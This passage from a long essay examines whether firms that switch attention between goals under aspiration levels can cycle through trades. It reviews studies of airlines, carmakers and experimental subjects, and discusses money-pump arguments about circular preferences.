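
Lower-ranked goals may fall by any amount. If every goal is satisfied, the firm accepts nothing.

Every swap that this firm accepts moves it up Encarnación's ordering, which compares the capped levels vᵢ(x) = min(xᵢ, kᵢ) in order of priority. The proof has three steps:

1. For each goal i ranked above a, both bundles reach the aspiration level, so vᵢ(x) = vᵢ(y) = kᵢ.
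2. The attended goal is below its aspiration level in y, so vₐ(y) = yₐ. Since xₐ and kₐ are both larger than yₐ, vₐ(x) is larger than vₐ(y).
3. The capped levels first differ at goal a, where x is higher. So x ranks above y.

Because the ordering is transitive, any series of accepted swaps leaves the firm with a bundle that ranks above the one it started with, so the swaps can't form a cycle.

The ordering favours a few swaps that the firm refuses. At C 8 and S 5, the firm turns down C 8 and S 9 because service would not improve, but the ordering ranks that bundle higher because it breaks ties by smoothness. The earlier utility function has no such tie-breaks and ignores smoothness until service reaches 10. Provided that levels can't be negative, it fits the firm's rule exactly, because the firm accepts any bundle that scores higher than its current one and refuses all others.

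To prevent cycles, the floor has to be at the aspiration level. Suppose the firm allows service to fall as low as 9 while it works on smoothness. From A, it accepts an option with service at 9 and smoothness at 12. Service is then below 10, so the firm attends to service and returns to A. Any floor below 10 permits such a cycle, because service can fall below the aspiration level without falling below the floor.

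### Floors under satisfied goals only

Floors at the aspiration levels are not enough if the firm has no fixed order of priority. Suppose it attends to the largest shortfall and refuses any swap that would take a satisfied goal below its aspiration level. It never swaps A for B or B for A, because either swap would do that. But the floors apply only to satisfied goals, so they protect neither goal when both are unmet.

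| Firm holds | Shortfall in C | Shortfall in S | Attended goal | Swap it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C 8, S 9 | 2 | 1 | Service | C 9, S 8 |
| C 9, S 8 | 1 | 2 | Smoothness | C 8, S 9 |

The firm is back where it started. An observer who studied it only when one of its two goals was satisfied would never see this cycle, and might wrongly conclude that its preferences were stable.

The firm could avoid this cycle by attending to each goal until it meets it. If it was already attending to service at C 8 and S 9, it would accept C 9 and S 8, then refuse to swap back because it would continue with service until it reached 10. Under this rule, satisfied goals stay satisfied, and the attended goal rises with every swap until the firm meets it, so no series of swaps can form a cycle. However, an identical firm that had begun with smoothness would exchange C 9 and S 8 for C 8 and S 9, so the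 ranking of goals that each firm acts on comes from its history.

A more cautious firm could accept only changes that make no goal worse. This also prevents cycles, but it may rule out almost every change. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a report that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level performance measures. Even with ten goals, if a change had an independent, even chance of lowering each one, only about one change in a thousand would lower none. In their simulations, acceptable changes became harder to find as people's decisions depended more on one another. Concentrating on one goal at a time makes acceptable changes easier to find because people can disregard the other goals, but disregarding them also makes cycles possible.

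### Judging by the worst shortfall

A firm can let unattended goals fall and still avoid cycles if it judges each offer by the largest shortfall that would remain. It trades y for x only if the largest shortfall in x is smaller than the largest in y. The largest shortfall therefore shrinks with every trade, so the firm can never return to a bundle it has given up.

The largest shortfall is 2 at both C 8, S 9 and C 9, S 8, so the firm won't swap one for the other. But it would exchange C 8, S 9 for C 8.6, S 8.5, which reduces the largest shortfall to 1.5, even though smoothness falls by half a point. The firm accepts a change only if every shortfall ends up smaller than the current largest one, so in effect every goal has a floor, which rises as the firm improves.

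An agent that takes every goal into account can still cycle if it scores changes instead of bundles. Munro and Sugden show this with a numerical example, adapted here so that the two goods are service and smoothness. The firm values a one-point gain in service at 12 and a one-point loss of smoothness at -10. It therefore moves from 1 point of service and 3 of smoothness to 2 of each, and then to 3 of service and 1 of smoothness, for a net gain of 2 each time. It then compares its position with the starting point. Gaining two points of smoothness is worth 17, and losing two points of service is worth -14, barely worse than the -13 for losing one. Going straight back has a net gain of 3, so the firm returns to where it began.

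These values are consistent with a theory by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which each further unit of loss matters less than the one before. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that consumers' choices cycle for this reason, and they designed their theory to exclude such cycles. A firm that judges bundles by their worst shortfall avoids these cycles as long as its aspiration levels are fixed, because each bundle's score is then the same wherever the firm starts.

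### When aspiration levels move

Suppose the firm holds B and has aspiration levels of 10 for both goals. It swaps B for a bundle with 9.5 on service and 9.5 on smoothness, which reduces its largest shortfall from 2 to 0.5. Later, its customers become less demanding and its rivals' production becomes smoother, so the firm adopts levels of 7 for service and 12 for smoothness. The new bundle is now 2.5 points short on smoothness, while B would meet both levels, so the firm swaps back. If the levels then return to 10 and 10, it will make the first swap again.

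Aspiration levels that follow the firm's own results need not cause such cycles. If both levels move halfway towards what the firm now gets, they fall from 10 to 9.75 after it accepts C 9.5 and S 9.5. The new bundle is then short by 0.25 and B is short by 1.75, so the firm keeps the new bundle.

This holds for any bundles, provided that all the levels move the same fraction λ of the way towards the bundle the firm holds. Let y be that bundle and x one that the firm gave up for y, so x had the larger worst shortfall. Then y must be higher than x on the goal where x was worst. After the levels move, the worst shortfall of y is (1 − λ) times its old value. The shortfall of x on its worst goal is (1 − λ) times its old value plus λ times the amount by which y exceeds x on that goal, so x is still worse than y. The same reasoning applies to every bundle the firm gave up earlier, so it never returns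 to any of them.

Munro and Sugden distinguish between what consumers own and what they are used to consuming. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning doesn't own that day's paper before buying it, but may still regard going without it as a loss. Aspiration levels based on a firm's past results resemble this habit and favour what the firm already has. Levels that a firm copies from its rivals or receives from head office can move away from its own results and make it want to return to an old bundle. A state-dependent utility function can represent the resulting choices if the state includes the aspiration levels.

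### Goals as constraints

In an organisation, floors can take the form of rules about how people do their jobs. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (Linder and Foss, 2018) describes Simon's 1964 warning that the idea of an organisational goal easily leads people to treat an organisation as a single actor. Simon's solution was to break these goals down into constraints on individuals in their roles. These constraints are only indirectly connected to anyone's personal reasons for taking the job.

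If Simon is right, customer service can still constrain decisions while the firm attends to smooth production. The head of production may want the smoothest possible schedule but have to reject any that makes deliveries late. When attention moves to service, the head of sales may instead have to reject any delivery promise that disrupts production. Similarly, a person planning meals can look for the cheapest diet with enough protein, or the most protein within a budget.

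Whether the firm cycles between A and B then depends on whether a target still constrains its choices after attention moves to another goal. If the head of production must still meet the service target, the firm won't exchange A for B. But a target can't work as a minimum while the firm is failing to meet it. At C 8 and S 9, someone who insisted on 10 points for both goals would have to reject not only C 9 and S 8 but also C 9 and S 9, which is a clear improvement. The firm needs a further rule for choosing between unsatisfactory bundles, and that rule determines whether it can cycle.

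Using goals as constraints is compatible with maximising. Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* classes converting goals into constraints as a method of optimising, along with trade-offs and goal programming. In *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, Mohr (1973) found that attempts by Simon and others to do without a concept of organisational goals were unconvincing in important respects. The results about cycles don't depend on that dispute, because they need only a rule that determines which offers the firm accepts.

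The table compares the rules. Aspiration levels are fixed except in the last two rows.

| Rule for accepting an offer | Cycle? | Representation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the attended goal and ignore the others | Yes, between A and B | No ordering of bundles; a utility that depends on the bundle held |
| Improve the highest-ranked unmet goal, with floors under the goals ranked above it | None | Encarnación's ordering, or an ordinary utility function without tie-breaks below the aspiration level |
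| Improve the goal with the largest shortfall, with floors under satisfied goals only | Yes, between C 8, S 9 and C 9, S 8 | No ordering of bundles; a utility that depends on the bundle held |
| Finish the current goal before switching, with floors under satisfied goals | None | A ranking of goals that depends on the firm's history |
| Improve at least one goal and lower none | None | An incomplete ordering |
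| Reduce the largest shortfall | None | The worst-shortfall function |
| Reduce the largest shortfall, with levels that all move by the same fraction towards the firm's own results | None | A utility that depends on the aspiration levels |
| Reduce the largest shortfall, with levels that change for outside reasons | Possible, between B and C 9.5, S 9.5 | A utility that depends on the aspiration levels |

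## What firms and experimental subjects do

Managers rarely get an offer to trade one bundle for another, so researchers have to infer a firm's rule from which goals improve and which get worse. Their findings bear on whether firms keep their goals in a fixed order, whether they protect goals they have met, and how far their aspiration levels move. *Structuring the situation* counts well over 200 studies of how organisations respond to missed targets. Most look only at profitability, and the article names just four that examine responses to several goals.

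### Which goal comes first

In one of the four, *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) proposed that general insurers have an aspiration level for size as well as for profit, and that they set the one for size by looking at other firms. He found that insurers grew more when they were below their aspiration level for size, especially if they had met their performance goals.

A strict order with profit first and size second would produce this pattern, but so would the worst-shortfall function, because a firm far below its profit target would work on profit. An insurer slightly below its profit target and far below its size target would work on profit under the strict order, but on size under the worst-shortfall function. An industry average can also hide differences between firms. Eling, Jia and Schaper found that insurers that first put profitability ahead of growth were more likely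 to end up with both, which implies that not all insurers start with the same order.

Low profits seem to make airlines respond more strongly to another goal, safety. A 2019 study by Gaba and Greve examined what airlines around the world did after a hull loss, an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Airlines can replace aircraft that seem unsafe, but they usually have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. Even so, the less profitable airlines responded more strongly. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Gaba and Greve's article in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

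No strict ranking of the two goals explains this. If profit came first, airlines with low profits should have reacted less to an accident, and if safety came first, profit should have made no difference. The worst-shortfall function also predicts a weaker reaction from an airline whose largest shortfall is in profit.

Gaba and Greve argue that managers of struggling firms give priority to the goal that matters more for survival. An agent with a single utility function could do the same. Suppose an accident would ruin a struggling airline with probability 0.5 and a prosperous one with probability 0.1. If new aircraft lower the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points, they raise the struggling airline's chance of survival by 1 point and the prosperous airline's by only 0.2 points. Both airlines could be maximising their chance of survival. A state-dependent utility function, with profitability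 as the state, would fit their behaviour equally well. A simpler explanation may be that a struggling airline loses passengers after an accident and sells the aircraft it no longer needs.

Managers may also turn to whichever goal makes them look successful. Hu describes an experiment and a field study by Audia and Brion in which managers had a primary and a secondary measure of performance. When the primary measure was low and the secondary was high, they tended to shift their attention to the secondary. This is the opposite of working on the goal below aspiration, and a fixed order of priority doesn't explain it either.

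Hu's own study follows 152 car models sold in the United States between 1980 and 2009, with about 20 yearly observations for each. Every model is rated from 1 to 5 on each of three goals: fuel efficiency, safety and reliability. Hu used the average rating in a model's category, such as small cars or minivans, as its aspiration level, and then estimated how quickly models improved on one goal when they were also below this level on another.

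Models that were below average on a goal tended to catch up. A model that was below average on both efficiency and safety caught up faster on efficiency and more slowly on safety than it otherwise would have. Hu infers that efficiency had the higher priority. But a shortfall in safety had no detectable effect on improvement in reliability, or vice versa, so one switching rule may not cover every pair of goals.

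An ordering with efficiency above safety would fit these results, but the estimates are averages over three decades and can't show that any one carmaker kept to that order. The priority may also have come from outside the firms. Fuel economy rose sharply in 1981 while safety fell, which Hu attributes mainly to federal fuel-economy rules and higher oil prices. Hu also found that the estimates fitted better when each car model had its own baseline rate of improvement, and took this as evidence that carmakers allocate attention differently. But different baselines show only that some models improved faster, and the carmakers could all have had the same priorities.

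### Whether firms protect goals they have met

Peter Madsen studied all large American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that their accident rates depended on how close they were to their profit targets. According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them. Accident rates shouldn't follow this pattern if airlines treated safety as a constraint on every decision. Madsen suggested that managers near the target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. Another possibility is that they postpone safety spending because a small saving could decide whether they reach the target.

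Madsen told BYU News that other industries would probably show the same pattern, since airlines are unusually safe and highly regulated (*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). But Gaba and Greve cite good evidence that safety records get worse when profits are low, which is hard to reconcile with fewer accidents at airlines far below their targets. Accident rates are also only indirect evidence of how much risk managers were willing to accept.

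The evidence from cars is mixed. Models that were above average on a goal tended to lose some of their lead, but efficient models that fell short on safety and reliable models that fell short on efficiency tended to lose less. Hu interprets this as a sign that attention had moved to the unmet goal. But the slower decline suggests that the goal they were already meeting was not being neglected. Some of the decline would also occur whatever the managers did, because a model with the top rating of 5 can only stay there or fall.

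In a separate analysis, Hu related each year's ratings to those of the year before. A model that was one standard deviation higher on efficiency tended to be about a third of a standard deviation lower on safety the next year. Higher safety had no significant effect on later efficiency. Carmakers may therefore have improved efficiency in ways that reduced safety, although this result doesn't distinguish models that had met their safety target from those that hadn't.

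Regulation and specialised staff can partly protect a goal when a firm turns to another. Hu points out that carmakers must keep some effort on safety and efficiency because the government sets requirements for both, and that specialised engineers can't easily move to another goal. In 2010, after a national safety recall, Toyota's project manager for vehicle safety, Seigo Kuzumaki, told *Automotive News* that the company was moving resources to safety. This might slow the development of new products, which Toyota was trying to avoid.

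Managers may not know that progress on one goal will harm another. Hu and Richard Bettis later used the same kind of analysis in *Multiple Organization Goals with Feedback from Shared Technological Task Environments* (2018) and found that when several goals depend on the same technology, the results can seriously mislead managers about what their decisions have achieved. They argue that the problem becomes intractable as the number of goals grows. If a lighter design saves fuel but protects passengers less, an observer who sees safety fall can't tell whether the managers accepted the loss or failed to foresee it.

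None of these studies reports what managers turned down. Suppose a carmaker improves efficiency while safety stays at its target. Its managers may have rejected less safe designs, which would show that they protect safety, or nobody may have proposed any, in which case the result doesn't show whether they do.

### How far aspirations move

Cyert and March proposed a formula for how aspiration levels change:

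Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Pₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁.

Here A is the aspiration level, P is the firm's own performance and C is the performance of comparable firms. The three weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for 10 and achieved 8 while comparable firms achieved 12 would next aim for 9.8.

The weight on rivals, a₃, matters because even a firm that judges offers by their worst shortfall can enter an exchange cycle if its aspiration levels follow its rivals' results. This can't happen to such a firm if its levels follow only its own results and all move at the same speed.

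Most researchers have had to estimate aspiration levels from past performance, because firms seldom reveal them. In *Aspiration Adaptation*, Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph observed them directly. Teams of MBA students ran a battery business in a simulation for up to eight simulated years. They divided research money between an old technology and a new one and set a sales target for each. The researchers compared Cyert and March's formula with three alternatives.

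The best fit came from a model in which a team compares itself separately with its own past and with its industry, and reacts differently above and below each benchmark. Cyert and March's formula fit less well. The worst fit came from a model in which firms below the industry average aim for that average, while the others aim for slightly more than they achieved before.

Reacting differently to success and failure need not cause cycles. Suppose a firm's aspiration levels depend only on its own results, but fall faster after a failure than they rise after a success. If the same two speeds apply to every goal, the firm still won't want to return to an old bundle. On every goal where the new bundle falls short, the level drops by the same fraction of the shortfall. Levels rise only on goals where the new bundle has a surplus, which doesn't make the old bundle more attractive.

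The weights also seem to depend on circumstances. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied the sales targets in managers' pay contracts at listed American firms between 2006 and 2016. In markets rich in opportunities, firms gave more weight to their previous target and their peers' results, and less to their own latest results. In unstable markets, they gave more weight to recent results, both their own and their peers', and less to the previous target. In complex markets, they gave more weight to their own latest results and less to the other two. However, a target in a pay contract may differ from the level that a manager considers good enough.

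A firm may have good reason to change its aspiration levels. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, notes that a long search may not be worthwhile when the value of the options keeps changing. Aspiration levels determine when a firm searches, so the best level depends on how turbulent its environment is. A firm could therefore change its targets without changing how it ranks final results.

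Individuals change their aspirations readily, too. In *Satisficing in sales competition* (2009), Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues had 128 students act as sellers, each competing with one other. For each of three possible levels of demand, the students chose how much to sell, predicted how much their rival would sell and stated the profit they aspired to. In the first 12 periods, the software rejected any plan whose expected profit fell short of an aspiration, and the student had to revise something. Most tended to change the aspiration. In the next 12 periods, students could keep plans that missed their aspirations, but most still chose plans that met them.

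These aspirations were partly bets, because the students had a 50% chance of being paid according to the aspirations they had achieved. A student who only wanted money would also have abandoned an aspiration that was out of reach.

### People who choose their own goals

In Selten's theory, an agent has only local rules for changing its aspirations. In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch tested the theory on people who managed a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Their later paper, *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, describes a market with delays and inertia. Participants had only qualitative information about how the market worked.

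Participants chose their own short-term goals, such as current profit or market share, and could check whether any set of aspiration levels was feasible.

Participants with at least median success changed their goals less often than the rest, and those who kept the same goals tended to earn higher profits. Persistence may not have caused the higher profits, since people who are doing well have little reason to change. When participants adjusted their aspiration levels, they mostly followed the theory's basic principles. Many reached levels that hardly changed for several periods, and these participants also tended to earn more.

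Some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable place to settle, which an agent with only local rules would have had no reason to do. They apparently compared their present position with what they might earn elsewhere, which they could do because their pay depended on total profit. The experiment therefore can't show that people lack a complete ordering of final results.

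### Circular choices between fixed options

None of these studies observed an exchange cycle. A firm that switches from service to smoothness because a supplier has failed is responding to a new situation. To find an exchange cycle, researchers have to keep the options and circumstances the same and see whether the choices still cycle.

Manzini and Mariotti collect the results of several experiments in which people chose between pairs of fixed options. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that 14% to 29% of choices among three options were cyclic, and that 64% of people produced at least one cycle. Roelofsma and Read used four options and found that 52% of choices contained a cycle. Blavatskyy found that 55% of participants violated transitivity.

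Random choice would also produce many cycles. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair among three options would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible patterns). With four options the rate would be 62.5% (40 of 64 patterns), which is higher than Roelofsma and Read found. Occasional slips are not enough to explain the results, though. A person with a clear ranking of three options who gets one comparison in twenty wrong would produce a cycle only about 5% of the time. Many participants must have been close to indifferent, chosen carelessly or had circular preferences.

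In Waite's experiments with grey jays, all the birds preferred one raisin in a 28-centimetre tube to two in a 42-centimetre tube, and those two to three in a 56-centimetre tube. Yet none preferred the one raisin to the three, and a quarter of the birds were consistently intransitive. Random choice is unlikely to explain why every bird agreed on the first two comparisons. A bird would choose in a circle if it ignored a difference of one raisin but not a difference of two, as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder.

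These results are evidence against a stable utility function for some people and birds, but they do not show that goal switching was the cause. The experiments did not record which goal the subject was attending to or whether an option reached an aspiration level.

### A swap and its reverse

A direct test would offer the same person a swap and later its reverse, and record the level and aspiration of each goal both times. Participants could run a simulated firm with the usual goals for service (C) and smoothness (S). While the firm holds bundle A (C 12, S 8), the participant can pay a small fee to exchange it for bundle B (C 8, S 12). Later the simulation gives the firm bundle B, whatever the participant chose, and offers to exchange it for A for the same fee. A second pair of bundles would test what happens when both goals are unmet.

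| How the participant judges offers | Pays to swap A and B | Pays to swap C 8, S 9 and C 9, S 8 |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal with the largest shortfall, ignoring the other | In both directions | In both directions |
| By the goal with the largest shortfall, with floors under satisfied goals | In neither direction | In both directions |
| By ranked goals, with service first | Only from B to A | Only towards C 9, S 8 |
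| By the worst shortfall that would remain | In neither direction | In neither direction |

A participant whose ordinary utility function gives service more weight would also pay in only one direction. The experimenter could distinguish this from a strict ranking by replacing the fee with a loss of smoothness points and increasing that loss. A participant with a strict ranking would accept any loss of smoothness to move from B to A, whereas one with an ordinary utility function would refuse once the loss was large enough.

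The experimenter would have to repeat the offers to separate preferences from mistakes, and keep demand and other conditions the same. If the reverse offer comes immediately, participants may notice that the offers form a circle and refuse in order to seem consistent, but if it comes much later, their aspiration levels may have changed. Recording those levels would show whether a reversal came with a change in aspirations, as a state-dependent utility function might predict.

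Paying participants is another difficulty, because any rule that rewards both goals gives participants a way to compare the two. Managers choosing between real plans for their own firms would therefore be the most informative subjects.

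## Whether a trader could drain the agent of money

A participant who paid for a swap and then for its reverse would lose two small fees. If the experimenter kept making both offers and the participant kept accepting, the loss would have no obvious limit. Since the 1950s, philosophers have used this possibility to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

### The department head's offers

The example comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which defends the claim that rational preferences are transitive. A cynical department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra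 $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank.

The department head knows Mr. S.'s preferences. For $25 he lets Mr. S. trade the assistant professorship for the associate one, and for another $25 he lets him trade that for the full professorship. He then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too.

Davidson and his co-authors credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Gustafsson (2022), who defends the argument at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*, dates the name "money pump" to 1965. He doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free. The paper's main objection was that Mr. S. can't choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he takes, he prefers another.

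In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz separates the two steps of the later argument. The first is that a trader can exploit an agent with circular preferences, and the second is that this makes the preferences irrational. The second step doesn't depend on whether such traders exist. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on a similar argument about bets. Lewis conceded that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and thought the real fault was holding two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. Gustafsson agrees that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. But a firm that wants to avoid losing money has to consider how likely it is to meet such a trader.

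### A hundred fees

Suppose the firm with goals for customer service (C) and production smoothness (S) holds bundle A (C = 12, S = 8) and 100 in cash. Its aspiration level is 10 for both goals, and it judges offers only by the goal it is attending to. A trader charges 1 for each swap between A and bundle B (C = 8, S = 12).

| Swap | Attended goal | Bundle after the swap | Cash after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
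| 1 | Smoothness | B | 99 |
| 2 | Service | A | 98 |
| 3 | Smoothness | B | 97 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 100 | Service | A | 0 |

After 100 swaps the firm has its original bundle and no money. The trader could also charge all 100 for the first swap, because the firm ignores cash when it judges an offer.

The firm differs from Mr. S., who has all three of his preferences at the same time. Gustafsson notes that, on the usual definition of strict preference, nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at once. The firm prefers B while it holds A and prefers A while it holds B, so each swap changes the standard by which it judges the next.

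Davidson and his co-authors suggested that if someone's valuation of an option changes, we can treat the option as a different alternative before and after the change. This was their reply to the objection that preferences can reasonably change over time. The firm could use the same defence by calling its bundles "A while service is short" and "A while smoothness is short". This would remove the contradiction, but the firm would still pay the fees. Davidson and his co-authors also preferred to treat preferences as lasting dispositions of people or firms, and the firm's disposition never changes. It reacts to each bundle the same way every time, which makes it easy to exploit.

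### When cash is a goal

A firm that is losing money should eventually attend to its cash. Suppose cash is a third goal with an aspiration level of 95, and the trader still charges 1. The firm still judges each offer only by the goal it is attending to.

If cash has first priority, the firm pays five fees, which reduce its balance to 95. That still meets the target, so it pays a sixth fee and has 94 left. Cash is now below its target, so the firm attends to cash and refuses to pay again, having lost 6 and holding A.

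If the firm attends to its largest shortfall, it pays for longer, because each bundle leaves one goal 2 points short. After six fees, cash is only 1 point short, so the firm pays a seventh. Cash is then 2 points short, which ties with the other goal. If the firm breaks the tie in favour of cash, it stops with B. Otherwise it pays an eighth fee, which leaves cash 3 points short, and stops with A.

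The loss thus depends on the surplus above the cash target, not on the firm's total wealth. A firm with 1,000,000 in cash and a target of 999,995 would also stop after six to eight fees. If the firm pursues whichever goal has the largest shortfall, the loss also depends on the units in which it counts cash. A firm that counted in half-units would be 2 half-units short after the sixth fee, and would stop after six or seven fees.

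These limits hold only if the fee stays small. When the firm has 95 in cash, it holds B, attends to service and would pay all 95 for the next swap. If it refused any fee that took its cash below 95, it would lose only 5 in all.

The trader could also exploit the firm's concern for cash. Suppose cash has first priority and the firm has stopped at 94. It would then judge offers by cash alone, so it would sell all of bundle A for 1, even if that left it with no service and no smoothness. The sale would bring its cash back to 95, and it would then pay up to 95 to recover the bundle. A cash target protects an agent from a long series of small fees, but not from every offer a trader could make.

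### When the cash target follows the balance

Suppose the target for cash moves halfway towards the firm's balance after each period, while the other two targets stay at 10. The firm that attends to its largest shortfall and resolves ties in favour of cash pays seven fees in the first period and stops with 93 left. The cash target then falls from 95 to 94, so cash is only 1 short and smoothness or service again has the largest shortfall.

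| Period | Cash target | Cash at the start | Cash after one fee | Shortfall in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 2 |
| 3 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 2 |
| 4 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 2 |

The firm pays one fee per period and has nothing left after 93 more periods. Its managers might not notice anything unusual, because every period ends like the first, with cash 2 below target.

If cash has first priority, the same adjustment doesn't restart the payments. The firm has 94, and its cash target falls to 94.5, then 94.25, then 94.125, but never reaches 94. The firm therefore keeps attending to cash and refusing to pay. If it instead sets each target equal to its latest balance, it resumes paying one fee per period.

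### Looking ahead

A common reply to the money pump, made by the philosopher Frederic Schick in 1986, is that an agent who sees where the trades are leading will stop. An argument about rationality also can't rely on a trader who knows more than the agent, since even a rational agent can lose to someone better informed. Defenders of the money pump argument therefore assume the agent knows in advance what offers are coming.

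Such an agent can use backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) gives a version in which Mr. S. starts with the full professorship. He could exchange it for the assistant professorship, then that for the associate one, and finally pay a small fee to return to the full professorship.

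He would pay at the last offer, because he prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor even after the fee. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave him a full professor minus the fee. He would rather remain an assistant professor, so he would refuse it. This means he can accept the first offer knowing he will stop there. He ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with, and pays nothing.

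Rabinowicz found a way round this defence. The trader is persistent and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, for three rounds in all. The number of trades then settles which job he ends up with:

| Trades made | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full professorship |
| 1 | Assistant professorship |
| 2 | Associate professorship |
| 3 | Full professorship, minus the fee |

In the last round Mr. S. will trade whatever he holds, because each trade gives him something he prefers. He can predict this in the middle round, so he knows that accepting then means one more trade in total than refusing. He always prefers the result of one more trade, so he accepts. In the first round he therefore expects to trade twice more whatever he does. He prefers the full professorship minus the fee, which he would end up with if he accepted, to the associate professorship, which he would end up with if he refused. He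 therefore accepts all three offers and has paid to end up with the job he started with.

This reasoning assumes that Mr. S. would trust himself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid that assumption with their Upfront Money Pump. The trader first invites Mr. S. to pay a small fee to keep the full professorship, which ends the dealings. If he refuses, the trader offers to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if he refuses that, for the assistant professorship. He would accept the last offer, so refusing the middle one would leave him with the assistant professorship. He prefers the associate professorship to that, so he would accept the middle offer. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave him with the associate professorship. He prefers the full professorship minus the fee, so he pays. Adding more steps, each a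 cent cheaper than the one before, can raise the initial payment above a million dollars.

The goal-switching firm would do better than Mr. S. if it could predict its next attended goal. Suppose a persistent trader will make a known number of offers to swap A and B. At the last offer, the firm will swap whichever bundle it holds. If it holds A at the offer before that, it can swap both times and finish with A, or swap only at the last offer and finish with B. It judges by smoothness, which favors B, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so the firm pays one fee however many offers there are. The Upfront Money Pump wouldn't work on it either, because the firm would hold A throughout and judge all the offers by smoothness, which gives a ranking with no cycle.

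But a goal-switching agent doesn't predict which goal it will attend to next, so it can't use this defence. Planning without that prediction isn't enough. While the firm holds A, it might plan to buy B and keep it, but once it holds B, it would make a new plan to buy A and keep that.

Short-sightedness is sometimes an advantage. If Mr. S. considered each offer on its own, he would refuse to pay for a job he already had, and so would escape the Upfront Money Pump. He would turn down the associate professorship and accept the assistant professorship for free. A trader therefore has to know both what the agent prefers and how far ahead it looks.

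### Keeping to a plan

Another reply is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A resolute agent picks a plan with a good outcome and follows it, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. The firm could plan to exchange A for B and then stop. If it kept to that plan after its attention moved to service, it would pay only once.

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could do this, and rejects each as a defence of circular preferences.

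| Account | How the agent keeps to the plan | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its present preference | Choosing what one prefers less, all things considered, is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to suit the plan | If the agent must give up its old preferences to escape, they were at fault |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to deviate | People can still break their plans, and a binding commitment would be an extra option that the original problem lacks |
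| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | That preference already belongs among its overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to act now, and a missed chance to keep one's money is a sunk cost |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump |

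These replies concern whether the preferences are rational, and are less useful to a trader who wants to take the firm's money. For example, a board could forbid managers to reverse any exchange within a year. Gustafsson would correctly say that such a firm faces a different decision problem, but the trader could still collect only one fee a year.

A rule of this kind suits a switching agent better than the earlier defences. Someone has to set it in advance, but doesn't have to predict which goal will need attention next. The rule must, however, override whichever goal the agent is attending to. For example, managers worried about service would have to keep B, with its 8 points of service, because of a decision they made when they were worried about smoothness.

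Rabinowicz agrees that resoluteness is useful but denies that rationality requires it. People differ in how well they can control their later choices, and someone who lacks this control can still decide rationally at each moment. Rabinowicz compares such a person to a couple who share their assets but trade separately. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can then lead them from x to y to z and back to x, even though neither has circular preferences.

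Rabinowicz also gives an example in which an agent can foresee a change in its own judgement. Suppose you think there is a one-in-five chance that a brainwashing will leave you too sceptical about some hypothesis. You would then consider it only 50% likely, although you now think that it would really be 75% likely in that case. A bookmaker sells you two bets:

- One costs 1 and pays 5 if the scepticism sets in.
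- The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if the scepticism doesn't set in.

Both prices are fair by your present probabilities. If you become sceptical, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for 10, which then seems fair to you, so you gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second. If you don't become sceptical, you get the refund and lose the 1 you paid for the first bet. You lose 1 either way, even though it was reasonable to distrust your later opinion. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable doesn't by itself prove that someone is irrational.

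The firm's later standard also differs from its present one, but the firm causes the change itself each time it swaps, and its managers have no reason to think their later concern for service will be a mistake. The example makes lost money weaker evidence of irrationality, but it doesn't excuse the firm for failing to notice the pattern.

### Agents with strict priorities

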